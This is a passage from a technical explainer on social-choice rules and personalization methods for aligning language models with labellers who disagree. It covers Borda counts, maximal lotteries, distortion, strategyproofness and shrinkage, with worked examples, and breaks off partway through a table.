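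The Borda rule also rewards labellers for misreporting. If two of the three people who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, red would drop from seven wins to five and blue would come first with six. Contractors who compare answers for pay have little reason to do this, but users who give feedback on a chatbot might.

The case for red is that everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe Borda as favouring options that are broadly acceptable over those that a narrower majority supports. They also report the standard criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people love or hate. Avoiding answers that many people dislike is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that gives everyone the same reply, but the summary example shows that it can leave most users with an answer they only tolerate.

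In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Maskin (2024) makes a stronger case with the same rankings, held by 45% and 55% of voters. He argues that green's position is evidence of how strongly voters prefer red to blue, or blue to red. Voters who prefer red put green between red and blue, which suggests a wide gap, while those who prefer blue put red directly after it. He proves that an observer with no prior reason to distinguish the options should expect a larger difference between two of them when a third is ranked between them.

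If the five people's utilities for the three colours are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a person's favourite is worth 0.75 on average, their second choice 0.5 and their last choice 0.25. Red's expected total is 3.0 and blue's is 2.75, so red is the better guess. But this depends on the gaps between those averages. If they were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 instead, blue would lead by 3.1 to 2.7.

Maskin would therefore let the ranking of two options depend on how many others each voter places between them, but on nothing else about the other options. He proves that Borda is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition and several undemanding ones, such as treating all voters alike. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to a finite number of voters.

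Maskin's argument is harder to apply to language models because it assumes a fixed list of options that an observer has no reason to tell apart. Answers sampled from a policy include near-copies, which an observer can easily recognise. If the policy produced five more versions of green, the people who prefer red would rank six answers between red and blue instead of one, without caring any more about the difference between red and blue.

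## Other rules for combining preferences

Pooled training follows the Borda count by default, but developers can train for a different rule. Some rules follow the majority, some protect the group that gets the least, and some give each group influence in proportion to its size. Developers can also keep several policies instead of one. Researchers judge these options partly by axioms, which are simple conditions a reasonable rule should meet, and partly by how much average benefit the rule can lose.

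### Axioms, and what Arrow's theorem rules out

Unanimity, which economists call Pareto optimality, requires a rule to rank A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B. Majority consistency requires the rule to rank an answer first if more than half of the labellers rank it first. Independence of copies requires that adding a near-copy of one answer doesn't change the other answers' chances.

If a reward model can give every answer any score, pooled training satisfies unanimity, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda count. It fails the other two axioms. In the earlier example with five people, red came first although three preferred blue, and adding extra wordings of the colours could change the winner.

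Real reward models are less flexible, because they compute all their scores from shared parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple case in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then fails unanimity as well, even if every labeller ranks all the answers and every pair counts equally. It also fails a stronger majority condition, which requires the fitted ranking to agree with the majority on every pair if some choice of weights makes that possible. The proof covers a wide family of convex losses, so replacing the logistic function with another standard curve would not help.

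A simplified version of their construction uses four answers to the painkiller question, each described by one number for detail and one for warnings. 60% of labellers give detail a weight of 1 and warnings a weight of 4. The other 40% dislike detail (a weight of −1) and ignore warnings (a weight of 0).

| Answer | Detail | Warnings | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
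| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone ranks D above C, but the best fit gives detail a weight of 0.19 and warnings a weight of 0.13, which puts C above D. The unanimous votes for D affect the weights only weakly because C and D are so alike, and the other five pairs largely decide the fit.

The violation here is tiny, and Ge and colleagues' proof also relies on near-identical answers. Large reward models learn their features during training, whereas the theorem assumes the features are fixed. The theorem shows that unanimity isn't guaranteed, but it gives little indication of how often a chatbot's reward model violates unanimity or how much harm that does.

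Ge and colleagues also give a rule that satisfies both conditions. It orders the answers by how many majority contests they win, then goes down that list and gives first place to the first answer that some set of weights can rank first without overriding a unanimous preference. It fills the remaining places in the same way. They did not test the rule on a language model. A later paper, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), reports an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than linear Bradley–Terry training on synthetic and real preference data. Copies may be easier to deal with, because a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can make it robust to them, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). In the earlier example with three wordings of red, three of blue and one of green, counting each wording of red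 or blue as a third of an answer would restore the original result.

No rule can satisfy every attractive axiom. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single collective ranking. Suppose such a rule works for every possible set of rankings, places one option above another whenever everyone does, and orders any two options based only on how people rank those two. The theorem shows that the rule must always copy the same person's ranking.

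Some rules may still be better than others, and a chatbot may still be able to serve people who disagree. Arrow's rules use only rankings and return one ranking for everyone. But random errors in people's choices carry some information about how strongly they feel, and a policy can vary its answers. Real labellers may also never produce the sets of rankings that cause trouble. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) similarly note that the classical theory's guarantees typically concern the worst case and ignore how real data are distributed.

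### Policies that no rival beats

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, chosen so that no other set beats it on average. If P(a ≻ b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, the lottery π solves

max over π of min over π′ of Σ π(a) P(a ≻ b) π′(b),

where the sum covers all pairs of answers. In other words, for each policy π, find the rival π′ that beats it most often, then choose the policy that does best against its worst rival. A rival can always copy π and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%. A standard result about two-player games says that some policy achieves it.

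In 2023, Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains language models towards this goal. Their method also keeps both policies close to the starting model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that without this restriction, the method's solution is the maximal lottery if people with no preference choose at random.

If there is a Condorcet winner, such as blue in the five-person example, the lottery always returns it. When preferences are circular, it chooses among the answers at random. Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer to a medium one, 60% prefer the medium one to a long one, and 55% prefer the long one to the short one. The maximal lottery then returns the short answer 29% of the time, the medium one 14% and the long one 57%. The long answer gets the largest share because the only answer that beats it, the medium one, loses heavily to the short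 one. The Borda count ranks the short answer first, with an average win rate of 57.5%.

The best argument for this rule is that people would not, on average, prefer any other policy to the one it chooses. The rule is also independent of copies, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that it is the only rule that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions for lotteries.

The main objection is that it can ignore a large minority. If 55% of people prefer the long painkiller answer and 45% the short one, the policy always gives the long one. When the policy mixes answers, the same question gets different replies for no reason a user could see.

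Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, an open language model with about two billion parameters. They asked it to name a favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons, using either ordinary RLHF or a self-play method that approximates the maximal lottery. With the five-person preferences, the RLHF model answered red almost every time and the self-play model answered blue. When they removed green, both models answered blue. With circular preferences, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour.

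This confirms that training can reach the solutions theory predicts, but only for one-word answers to a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with general preference models, described earlier, used ordinary prompts and a related training method, but showed no advantage over Bradley–Terry after correcting for length.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure how much average utility a rule can lose because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Their measure, distortion, is the average utility of the best policy divided by that of the policy the rule produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the rule's policy might achieve only half the average utility of the best policy.

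They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, so that

P(person prefers x to y) = σ(b(u(x) − u(y))).

The number b is the same for everyone and measures how consistently people choose. They also assume unlimited comparisons. If each person supplies only one, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

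when there are many possible answers. Nash learning achieves this value exactly. Without a limit on drifting from the starting model, the distortion of the Borda count, and so of ordinary RLHF and DPO, is at most the square of it.

| b | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, and the best guarantee for any rule | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
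| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The upper bound may overstate the Borda count's losses. Gölz and colleagues prove only that its distortion is always worse than the best possible and that, when b is large, it is at least about b, or twice the best possible.

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose b is 5, and 19.9% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Then every pair of answers splits people evenly, so the comparisons give no way to single out A. But A is worth 0.199 on average, and each of the others only 0.080. With many answers, any rule will almost certainly miss A and choose one whose average value is about 2.5 times lower. If each person makes several comparisons, a rule could use the links between them to find A. The limit still applies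 to rules that give an answer no more than an equal share of the probability if it loses to every other answer, as both the Borda count and Nash learning do.

Nash learning reaches the limit because its policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, so a change in the utility gap affects choices most when the gap is small. A policy can therefore offset a few people's large losses with many people's small gains, but only up to the limit, which is the ratio of the curve's slope at zero to its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1.

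RLHF's worst case becomes much worse when the policy has to stay close to the starting model. Suppose b is 5 and 97% of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and the other two at 0. The starting model almost never writes C, so training can only shift the policy between A and B. A is better on average, at 0.194 compared with 0.03, and it wins 71% of direct comparisons with B. But if 99% of the answers that developers draw for comparison are C, the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. A does so 3.2% of the time and B 3.6%, so RLHF favours B, and the average value of its answers can be up to 6.5 times lower than if it had favoured A. Nash learning compares A with B directly and chooses A.

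Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with b, and that it has no upper limit if developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing each one independently. These results require comparison data that differ greatly from the starting model's output. Whether RLHF can do this badly when the data come from the starting model is an open question. The bounds also describe the worst-case population, so they do not predict how much benefit a typical chatbot loses.

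### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks for the policy

max over π of min over groups g of (average score of π for group g).

Suppose 90% of users are like Ruth, for whom the short painkiller answer is worth 1 and the long one 0. The other 10% are like Omar, for whom the long answer is worth 2 and the short one 0. Always giving the short answer produces the highest average, 0.9, but leaves people like Omar with nothing. If we ignore the penalty for drifting, the max-min policy gives the long answer a third of the time, which is worth an average of 0.67 to each group.

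The argument for max-min is that it prevents a small group from losing everything merely because it is small. But the policy would be the same even if people like Omar made up only 0.1% of users, so a tiny group can make the policy much worse for everyone else.

Another objection is technical and may be more serious. Max-min depends on a constant in each group's scores that comparisons leave arbitrary. If a second fit added 1 to both scores for people like Ruth, it would predict the same choices, but the max-min policy would give the long answer two-thirds of the time. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as equally well off before they can find the worst-off group. As Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, some methods instead minimise the largest training loss of any group. The constants cancel in the loss,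 but a group whose members choose erratically has a high loss under any policy, so these methods may prioritise the group with the noisiest choices instead of the worst-off group.

### Influence in proportion to size

The simplest proportional rule is to pick a labeller at random for each request and give that person's favourite answer. With the same users, the long answer appears 10% of the time. The mixtures of reward functions described earlier work in a similar way if developers pick one function at random for each request according to its weight.

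This rule gives every group some influence without letting a tiny group take over, and nobody can gain by lying about their favourite. But because the person the rule draws is usually not the person asking, only 82% of users get the answer they prefer, compared with 90% if everyone gets the short answer.

The random draw also misses compromises. Suppose a medium-length answer is worth 0.8 to people like Ruth and 1.6 to people like Omar. It is nobody's favourite, so the draw never picks it. Another proportional rule maximises a product of the groups' average utilities, each raised to the power of the group's share of users:

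u(Ruth's group)^0.9 · u(Omar's group)^0.1.

The policy that maximizes this product gives the short answer half the time and the medium one half the time. It is worth 0.9 to people like Ruth, the same as the random draw, and 0.8 to people like Omar, who got only 0.2 from the draw. Doubling one group's utilities does not change which policy is best, so developers don't need a common unit. They still need to decide where each group's zero lies, which they can't learn from comparisons.

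### Keeping several policies

With only the short and long answers available, the rules treat the two groups as follows.

| Rule | Worth to people like Ruth | Worth to people like Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count or maximal lottery | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Max-min | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Random draw | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| A separate policy for each group | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 |

Separate policies do best because the two groups no longer have to share an answer. But people belong to many groups at once. If developers sort users by ten yes-or-no characteristics, there can be 1,024 combinations, most of which would have too little data to train a policy.

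Brodkey and colleagues avoid this with a method that needs one comparison from each person. For each group, the method keeps a weight and a set of probabilities for the possible answers. It gives each user a weighted mixture of the probabilities for all the groups they belong to, and uses their comparison to update those groups. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The guarantee is better for groups whose members agree, and if they all share a favourite answer that the policy is free to give, distortion approaches 1. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

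They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one choice per person. They measured each policy's distortion for a group, which is the average rating achieved by the group's best fixed policy divided by the average rating achieved by the policy being tested. In the worst-served of six overlapping groups, distortion averaged 1.08 for the new method and 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning was worse than no training for the worst-served group, although it raised the average rating over everyone. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of sixteen different personas. The corresponding distortions were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers.

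These are choices among four coffees and among six ready-made answers, and Brodkey and colleagues did not train a language model to write its own answers. They also selected some groups for having tastes that differed from the average, which favours a method that treats groups separately.

To keep several policies, developers must know which groups matter and who belongs to them. Age or profession may be a poor guide to whether someone likes short answers. Separate policies also can't settle disagreements among labellers about whether a chatbot should comply with a request at all, because someone who thinks it should refuse won't be satisfied if it still complies for other people.

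### Labellers who misreport

Like the Borda count in the five-person example, some of the alternatives can reward labellers for lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers. Suppose Ruth now cares only about brevity and Omar only about safety information. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on safety information.

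If Ruth and Omar both choose honestly, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks A, which is worth 0.5 to Ruth. Now suppose Ruth makes her comparisons as if she disliked safety information as much as she likes brevity. The two features cancel, so her apparent value for A drops to 0 and the total for A falls to 0.5. The method now picks B, which is worth 0.75 to her and nothing to Omar.

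A labeller can also manipulate max-min training by lying. If Omar gives each feature a weight of 0.5, A is worth 0.5 to both labellers, and the method picks A when both choose honestly. If Ruth tells the same lie, A appears to be worth nothing to her, so the method switches to B if it has to pick a single answer.

One labeller can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody values but that their preferred answer contains. A method that maximises total value then picks an answer worth almost nothing to the group, even with unlimited data.

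A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of labellers, or 2.5% with 40 labellers. Their proof builds on a classic result that a strategyproof voting rule must follow one fixed voter, choose from a fixed pair of options, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds. Suppose each of the 40 labellers has a favourite answer that is worthless to everyone else, and all of them rank the same compromise a very close second. The compromise would satisfy everyone almost completely, but a rule that follows a randomly drawn labeller never selects it.

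Their own method leaves labellers a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results. It estimates each labeller's weight on every feature, then takes the median weight across labellers. Suppose three labellers' weights on length are −2, 1 and 3. The average is 0.67 and the median is 1, so using either leads to long answers. If the first labeller exaggerates and reports −100, the average falls to −32 and a policy based on it switches to short answers, but the median is still 1. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

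Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain from lying shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The policy also approaches the best average as the number of labellers and the number of comparisons from each one both grow. This requires that the comparisons cover the relevant features well and that the policy can vary each feature independently. Language models would often break the second condition, because adding safety information usually makes an answer longer. The work is entirely theoretical. Like other majority rules, the median also ignores how strongly the people on the losing side feel.

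## What a few judgements can reveal about a new labeller

Voting rules combine the preferences of people whose comparisons are already in the data. Lena has only just started using the chatbot, so her comparisons are not in the data. To predict her choices, a model can use only her four comparisons and what it learned from other people.

### The adaptation task

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally. Developers collect comparisons from a sample of labellers, record the labeller's anonymous ID with each one, and train a model whose predictions can depend on the labeller. When Lena arrives, they give the model her support set and measure its pairwise accuracy on her other comparisons. The paper distinguishes this from predicting new choices by labellers seen in training, where a model can do well by memorising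 something about each ID, which doesn't help it predict Lena's choices.

How much it helps to know the labeller depends on whether labellers disagree with each other or are each inconsistent. Let z be the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B. A chatbot that chooses without knowing the labeller can pick the preferred answer with probability at best max(average of z, 1 − average of z). If it knows each labeller's z, this rises to the average of max(z, 1 − z) when labellers differ enough in which answer they favour, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose 51% of people always prefer A and 49% always prefer B. Knowing the labeller then raises the chatbot's success rate from 51% to 100%. If instead everyone prefers A 51% of the time, the success rate stays at 51%.

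The other labellers matter because four comparisons can't distinguish between every explanation of Lena's choices. Suppose 45% of the training labellers like short answers in general, 5% like them only for medical questions, and 50% like long answers. Each labeller picks the answer that fits their taste 80% of the time. Lena picks the short answer to four medical questions. Her picks fit the first two tastes equally well, but the first is nine times as common, so there is about a 90% chance that she likes short answers in general. If the 45% and the 5% were swapped, that chance would be only about 10%.

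A model can learn these proportions only from a varied group of labellers. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average loss in the training data can be from its true average in the population. The bound depends mainly on

(W/n + B) / m,

where m is the number of labellers, n is the number of comparisons from each, W is the variance of the loss within one labeller's comparisons, and B is the variance between labellers' average losses. Suppose W is 0.09 and B is 0.01. Ten labellers with unlimited comparisons give 0.001, while a hundred labellers with ten comparisons each give 0.00019. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one comparison per labeller. But single comparisons can't show which tastes go together in one person, so training a model to adapt still requires several from at least some labellers.

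### One person or a group

The new labeller may also be a group, such as the nurses at a hospital that has just bought the chatbot. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) used answers to opinion surveys to test adaptation to US demographic groups, countries and individuals. The model had to predict the share of a group's members who chose each option, or the one option an individual chose.

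Suppose 60% of the nurses prefer the short painkiller answer. A model that predicts 60% is right about the group. But Lena, one of the nurses, might have a 95% or a 5% chance of picking the short answer, and 60% is a poor prediction either way.

Support sets for a group also differ from those for an individual. One comparison from each of forty nurses would estimate the group's 60% with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Forty comparisons from Lena would reveal a lot about her but very little about her colleagues. In the group tests by Zhao and colleagues, each example in the support set was an average over a group's survey respondents, so 15 examples contained much more information than 15 judgements by one person. Their individual tests used 12 answers from each person to predict another 18.

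### Using the pooled model without adapting it

The simplest way to serve Lena is to ignore her comparisons and use the pooled model. In the 2022 test by Ouyang and colleagues described earlier, pooled reward models were 69.6% accurate on labellers whose comparisons were not in the training data, compared with 72.4% on those whose comparisons were.

This was a mild test because OpenAI had screened and coached its labellers. In the screening, candidates ranked sets of answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own rankings. Someone with very different tastes would have been less likely to get the job. OpenAI then told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data.

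Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate set of labellers who did not take the screening test. These labellers preferred the new models to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. They also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labellers, so screening can't be the only source of agreement. But both groups came from the same two vendors, and GPT-3 was so much weaker at following instructions that people with different tastes could easily agree that the new models were better.

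A small accuracy gap between seen and unseen labellers also doesn't show that adaptation is unnecessary. If half the labellers in each group are like Ruth and half are like Omar, a pooled model gets 50% in both groups on the pairs on which Ruth and Omar disagree. The gap is zero, although a model adapted to each person's taste could do much better. To measure the value of adaptation, developers have to compare an adapted model with a pooled one on the same unseen labellers.

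### Demographics as a substitute for comparisons

A chatbot may learn less about Lena's preferences from her age and profession than from her opinion of four pairs of answers, even if preferences really do differ between groups. Suppose 60% of people under 40 usually prefer short answers, compared with 40% of older people. A guess about Lena's usual preference based on her age would then be right 60% of the time. If she follows that preference in 80% of comparisons, a guess based on one comparison would be right 80% of the time, and a guess based on the majority of three would be right about 90% of the time.

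Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of information directly in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They trained a language model on half the people in each dataset and tested it on the other half, giving it nothing about the person, their demographics, or some of their earlier answers. Earlier answers significantly improved predictions on all four large datasets. Demographics generally added little, except on a US opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive. The researchers also tested PRISM, but it had only about 8,000 usable choices and the results were too noisy to be conclusive.

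They then grouped people by their answers, without using demographics. On the opinion survey, one group was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal. On a dataset about toxic chatbot conversations, the groups cut across every demographic category. Demographics can therefore be useful when the questions are known to divide demographic groups, but there is no obvious reason to expect those groups to differ in their preference for short answers.

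Demographics can also appear more useful than they are if researchers test only on people in the training data. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict how 2,614 people rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people in the training data, though adding an ID number improved them much more. The four attributes made almost no difference for new people. The gains from demographics came mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique. If the training data contain only one woman over 70 with a doctorate, a model can use that description to identify her and learn how she rates texts, without learning anything about other women like her.

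In the workshop paper *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested whether demographics explain how PRISM participants used the 0–100 rating scale. Raj gave each person a slope, which measures how much their ratings rise with a reward model's score, and an offset, which measures how generously they rate overall, and tested both for links with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After a correction for the number of tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Raj estimates that offsets have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. Accounting for gender would reduce it to about 10.7.

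This is good evidence that demographics can't replace a person's own ratings when the aim is to correct for how they use the scale. It is weaker evidence about taste, because two people with the same slope and offset may still prefer different answers.

### Why a separate fit fails

Four comparisons are far too few to train a reward model on Lena's choices alone, which would be the obvious alternative to relying on demographics. Suppose a model scores answers by adding up four weighted features: length, number of warnings, formality and use of lists. If her four pairs differ in these features in independent ways, then for each of the 16 possible patterns of picks, some set of weights reproduces it. The model could fit her choices perfectly even if she had tossed a coin each time, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that it had learned her taste. A full reward model has billions of weights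 instead of four.

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each group on 15 or 20 examples. These reward models did worse than language models fine-tuned directly on the group's answers. The researchers suggest the reward models may have overfitted, meaning they learned accidental features of a small sample.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage combines Lena's own estimate with the population average. Let θ be the strength of her preference for short answers. Across the population, θ has mean μ and variance τ². Her comparisons give an estimate x, which equals θ plus a random error with mean zero and variance V. The combined estimate is

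ωx + (1 − ω)μ,

where ω is the weight on her own data. Its error is ω(x − θ) − (1 − ω)(θ − μ). If the random error is unrelated to θ, the expected squared error over people drawn from the population is

ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ².

The first term is the cost of trusting noisy personal data, and the second is the cost of treating Lena as average. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives ωV = (1 − ω)τ², and therefore

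ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

If people hardly differ, τ² is small and the formula gives little weight to Lena's own data. As she makes more comparisons, V falls and this weight approaches 1. Suppose τ² = 1 and V = 10/n after n comparisons.

| Comparisons | Weight on her own data | Error, own data only | Error, average only | Error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
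| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

If the population mean is 0 and the estimate from Lena's data alone is 1.5, the combined estimate is 0.5 after five comparisons and 1.2 after forty. With five comparisons, her own data are a worse guide than the population mean, but combining the two is better than using either alone.

Developers can estimate τ² from seen labellers. Separate estimates for each labeller, based on a few comparisons, vary partly because people differ and partly because of random error. If these estimates have a variance of 3 and the average error variance is 2, the remaining 1 is an estimate of τ².

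Shrinkage reduces the average error, but it can increase the error for people with unusual tastes. With five comparisons, anyone more than two standard deviations from the mean would on average get a better estimate from their own data alone. Shrinkage pulls their estimates towards a population they don't resemble, most strongly when they have given the least data.

### Shrinkage on real ratings

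PEBS applies this formula to each person's slope and offset. Raj first trained a reward model on pooled PRISM comparisons, then modelled each person's rating of an answer as

rating = slope × score + offset + random error.

He fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 people with at least six ratings, shrank the slopes and offsets towards the population's, and used the lines to predict ratings he had held back. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size that gives large errors more weight.

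| Method | Error (points out of 100) | Change from a shared line |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The 8.58% improvement amounts to about two points, which still leaves a typical error of 23 points. The improvement fell to 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from their earlier ones, and to 5.88% when he held back whole conversations. Shrinking only the offsets gave 7.46%, so most of the benefit comes from learning that some people give higher ratings than others. Part of the gain from offsets remained when he shuffled the reward model's scores, so that part doesn't depend on how well the model scores answers.

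Shrinkage has the clearest advantage over separate fits for new labellers. Separate lines matched the shared line only at about 20 ratings per person, while shrinkage beat it from five. At about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the shared line. This shouldn't happen on average if the weights are right and the errors are independent, so some assumption behind the formula must fail with so little data. Raj recommends using the shared line until a person has given five ratings.

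### Differences in scale and differences in taste

Better predictions of ratings do not necessarily help a chatbot choose an answer. Raj proves that if a person's slope a is positive, adjusting the scores cannot change which answer wins. With offset b, the adjusted gap between two answers is

(a·r(A) + b) − (a·r(B) + b) = a(r(A) − r(B)),

which has the same sign as the original gap. On PRISM, pairwise accuracy was 68.34% both with the shared line and with PEBS. One person in the sample had a slightly negative slope, but this did not affect the result.

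Suppose a pooled reward model scores the long painkiller answer 2, the short one 1, and an answer with a dangerous dose −1. A harsh marker with a slope of 10 and an offset of 30 would rate them 50, 40 and 20. A generous one with a slope of 5 and an offset of 80 would rate them 90, 85 and 75. Their ratings differ, but both markers put the answers in the same order. Ruth puts the short answer first, and no positive slope can produce that order. A negative slope would put the short answer above the long one, but it would also put the dangerous answer above both.

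Comparisons already remove the offset, but the slope still affects how confident the model should be in its prediction. PEBS reduced the average Bradley–Terry loss on PRISM by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero, so most of the improvement came from a minority of comparisons. Raj found a gain of only 0.47% on MultiPref, where people state preferences on a five-point scale, and attributes the small gain to data that don't fit the method's assumptions.

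Raj also used the adjusted scores to relabel comparisons and trained new policies on the new labels. Pairwise accuracy on new people rose by 8.8 points with one language model and 12.9 with another. If both answers in a pair get the same person's slope and offset, the original scores would have given the same winners, so these gains probably come from the relabelling and not from the personal adjustment.

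To serve Ruth, a model has to change what it scores highly. For example, it could score accuracy and brevity separately and give brevity more weight for her than for Omar. Shrinkage can then apply to the weight on brevity, which starts at the population average and moves towards the estimate from Ruth's comparisons as she makes more of them.

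## Adapting by fitting a few weights

If a reward model gives each answer several scores and each labeller their own weights, the score of answer y to prompt x for labeller u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

A large neural network computes the base reward functions φ_1 to φ_K, which are the same for every labeller. Each labeller u has their own K weights, w_u. When Lena starts using the chatbot, developers keep the base functions fixed and fit only her weights, so they use her four comparisons to estimate a handful of numbers instead of billions.

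Suppose one base function measures quality and another measures brevity.

| Answer | Quality | Brevity | Ruth's score (weights 1 and 1) | Omar's score (weights 1 and −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Short | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Dangerous dose | −3 | 1 | −2 | −3.5 |

Ruth's score puts the short answer first and Omar's the long one, but both put the dangerous answer last.

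*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the idea comes from recommender systems. These systems keep a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, and the system fills them by assuming that every row is a mixture of a few basic rows. A language model can write far too many texts for each to have its own column, so a neural network computes a text's score in each basic row from the text itself.

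### Two stages

Training uses comparisons from many labellers and needs the labeller's ID for each one.

1. Choose starting values for the base functions and for every labeller's weights.
2. For each comparison by labeller u, compute the loss −log σ(w_u · [φ(winner) − φ(loser)]).
3. Adjust the base functions and the weights together to reduce the average loss, and repeat.

Adaptation uses only the newcomer's support set.

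4. Freeze the base functions. For each comparison, compute the difference d = φ(winner) − φ(loser).
5. Find the weights w that minimise the sum of −log σ(w · d), usually with a penalty or a limit on w.
6. Score new answers with w · φ.

Adaptation is an ordinary logistic regression, whose loss is convex and so has no false minima. Training is harder because both the weights and the base scores are unknown, and the loss depends on their product. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that the results varied widely with the starting values. Their method, PReF, therefore puts the labellers' picks in a table with a row for each labeller and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table, and training starts from those.

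Even a perfect fit leaves the base functions partly arbitrary. If we replace quality and brevity in the example with their sum and their difference, Ruth's weights become 1 and 0, Omar's become 0.25 and 0.75, and every final score stays the same. Doubling all the base scores and halving all the weights also leaves the final scores unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the base scores or the weights tended to grow too large, so they added a penalty on large weights to prevent it. Training doesn't guarantee that a base function will match any quality that people have a name for, although Barreto and colleagues, who proposed the same model and called it reward features, expect the weighted sum to make the model easier to interpret.

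### A fit with one weight

Suppose the model has a single base function, brevity, with weight w. In each of Lena's four pairs, the shorter answer scores 1 point higher on brevity, and she picks it every time. The total loss on her choices is 4 log(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows. The best weight is therefore infinite, and with that weight the model predicts that she will never pick a longer answer.

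A prior prevents this. It states which weights are plausible before Lena has made any comparisons. With a standard normal prior, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, developers add w²/2 to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = 4 / (1 + e^w),

and the solution is about 1.04. The predicted chance that Lena prefers the short answer in a similar pair is σ(1.04), or 74%. This is shrinkage again, applied to a weight instead of a rating.

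| Picks of the short answer | Weight without a prior | Prediction | Weight with the prior | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 100% | 0.40 | 60% |
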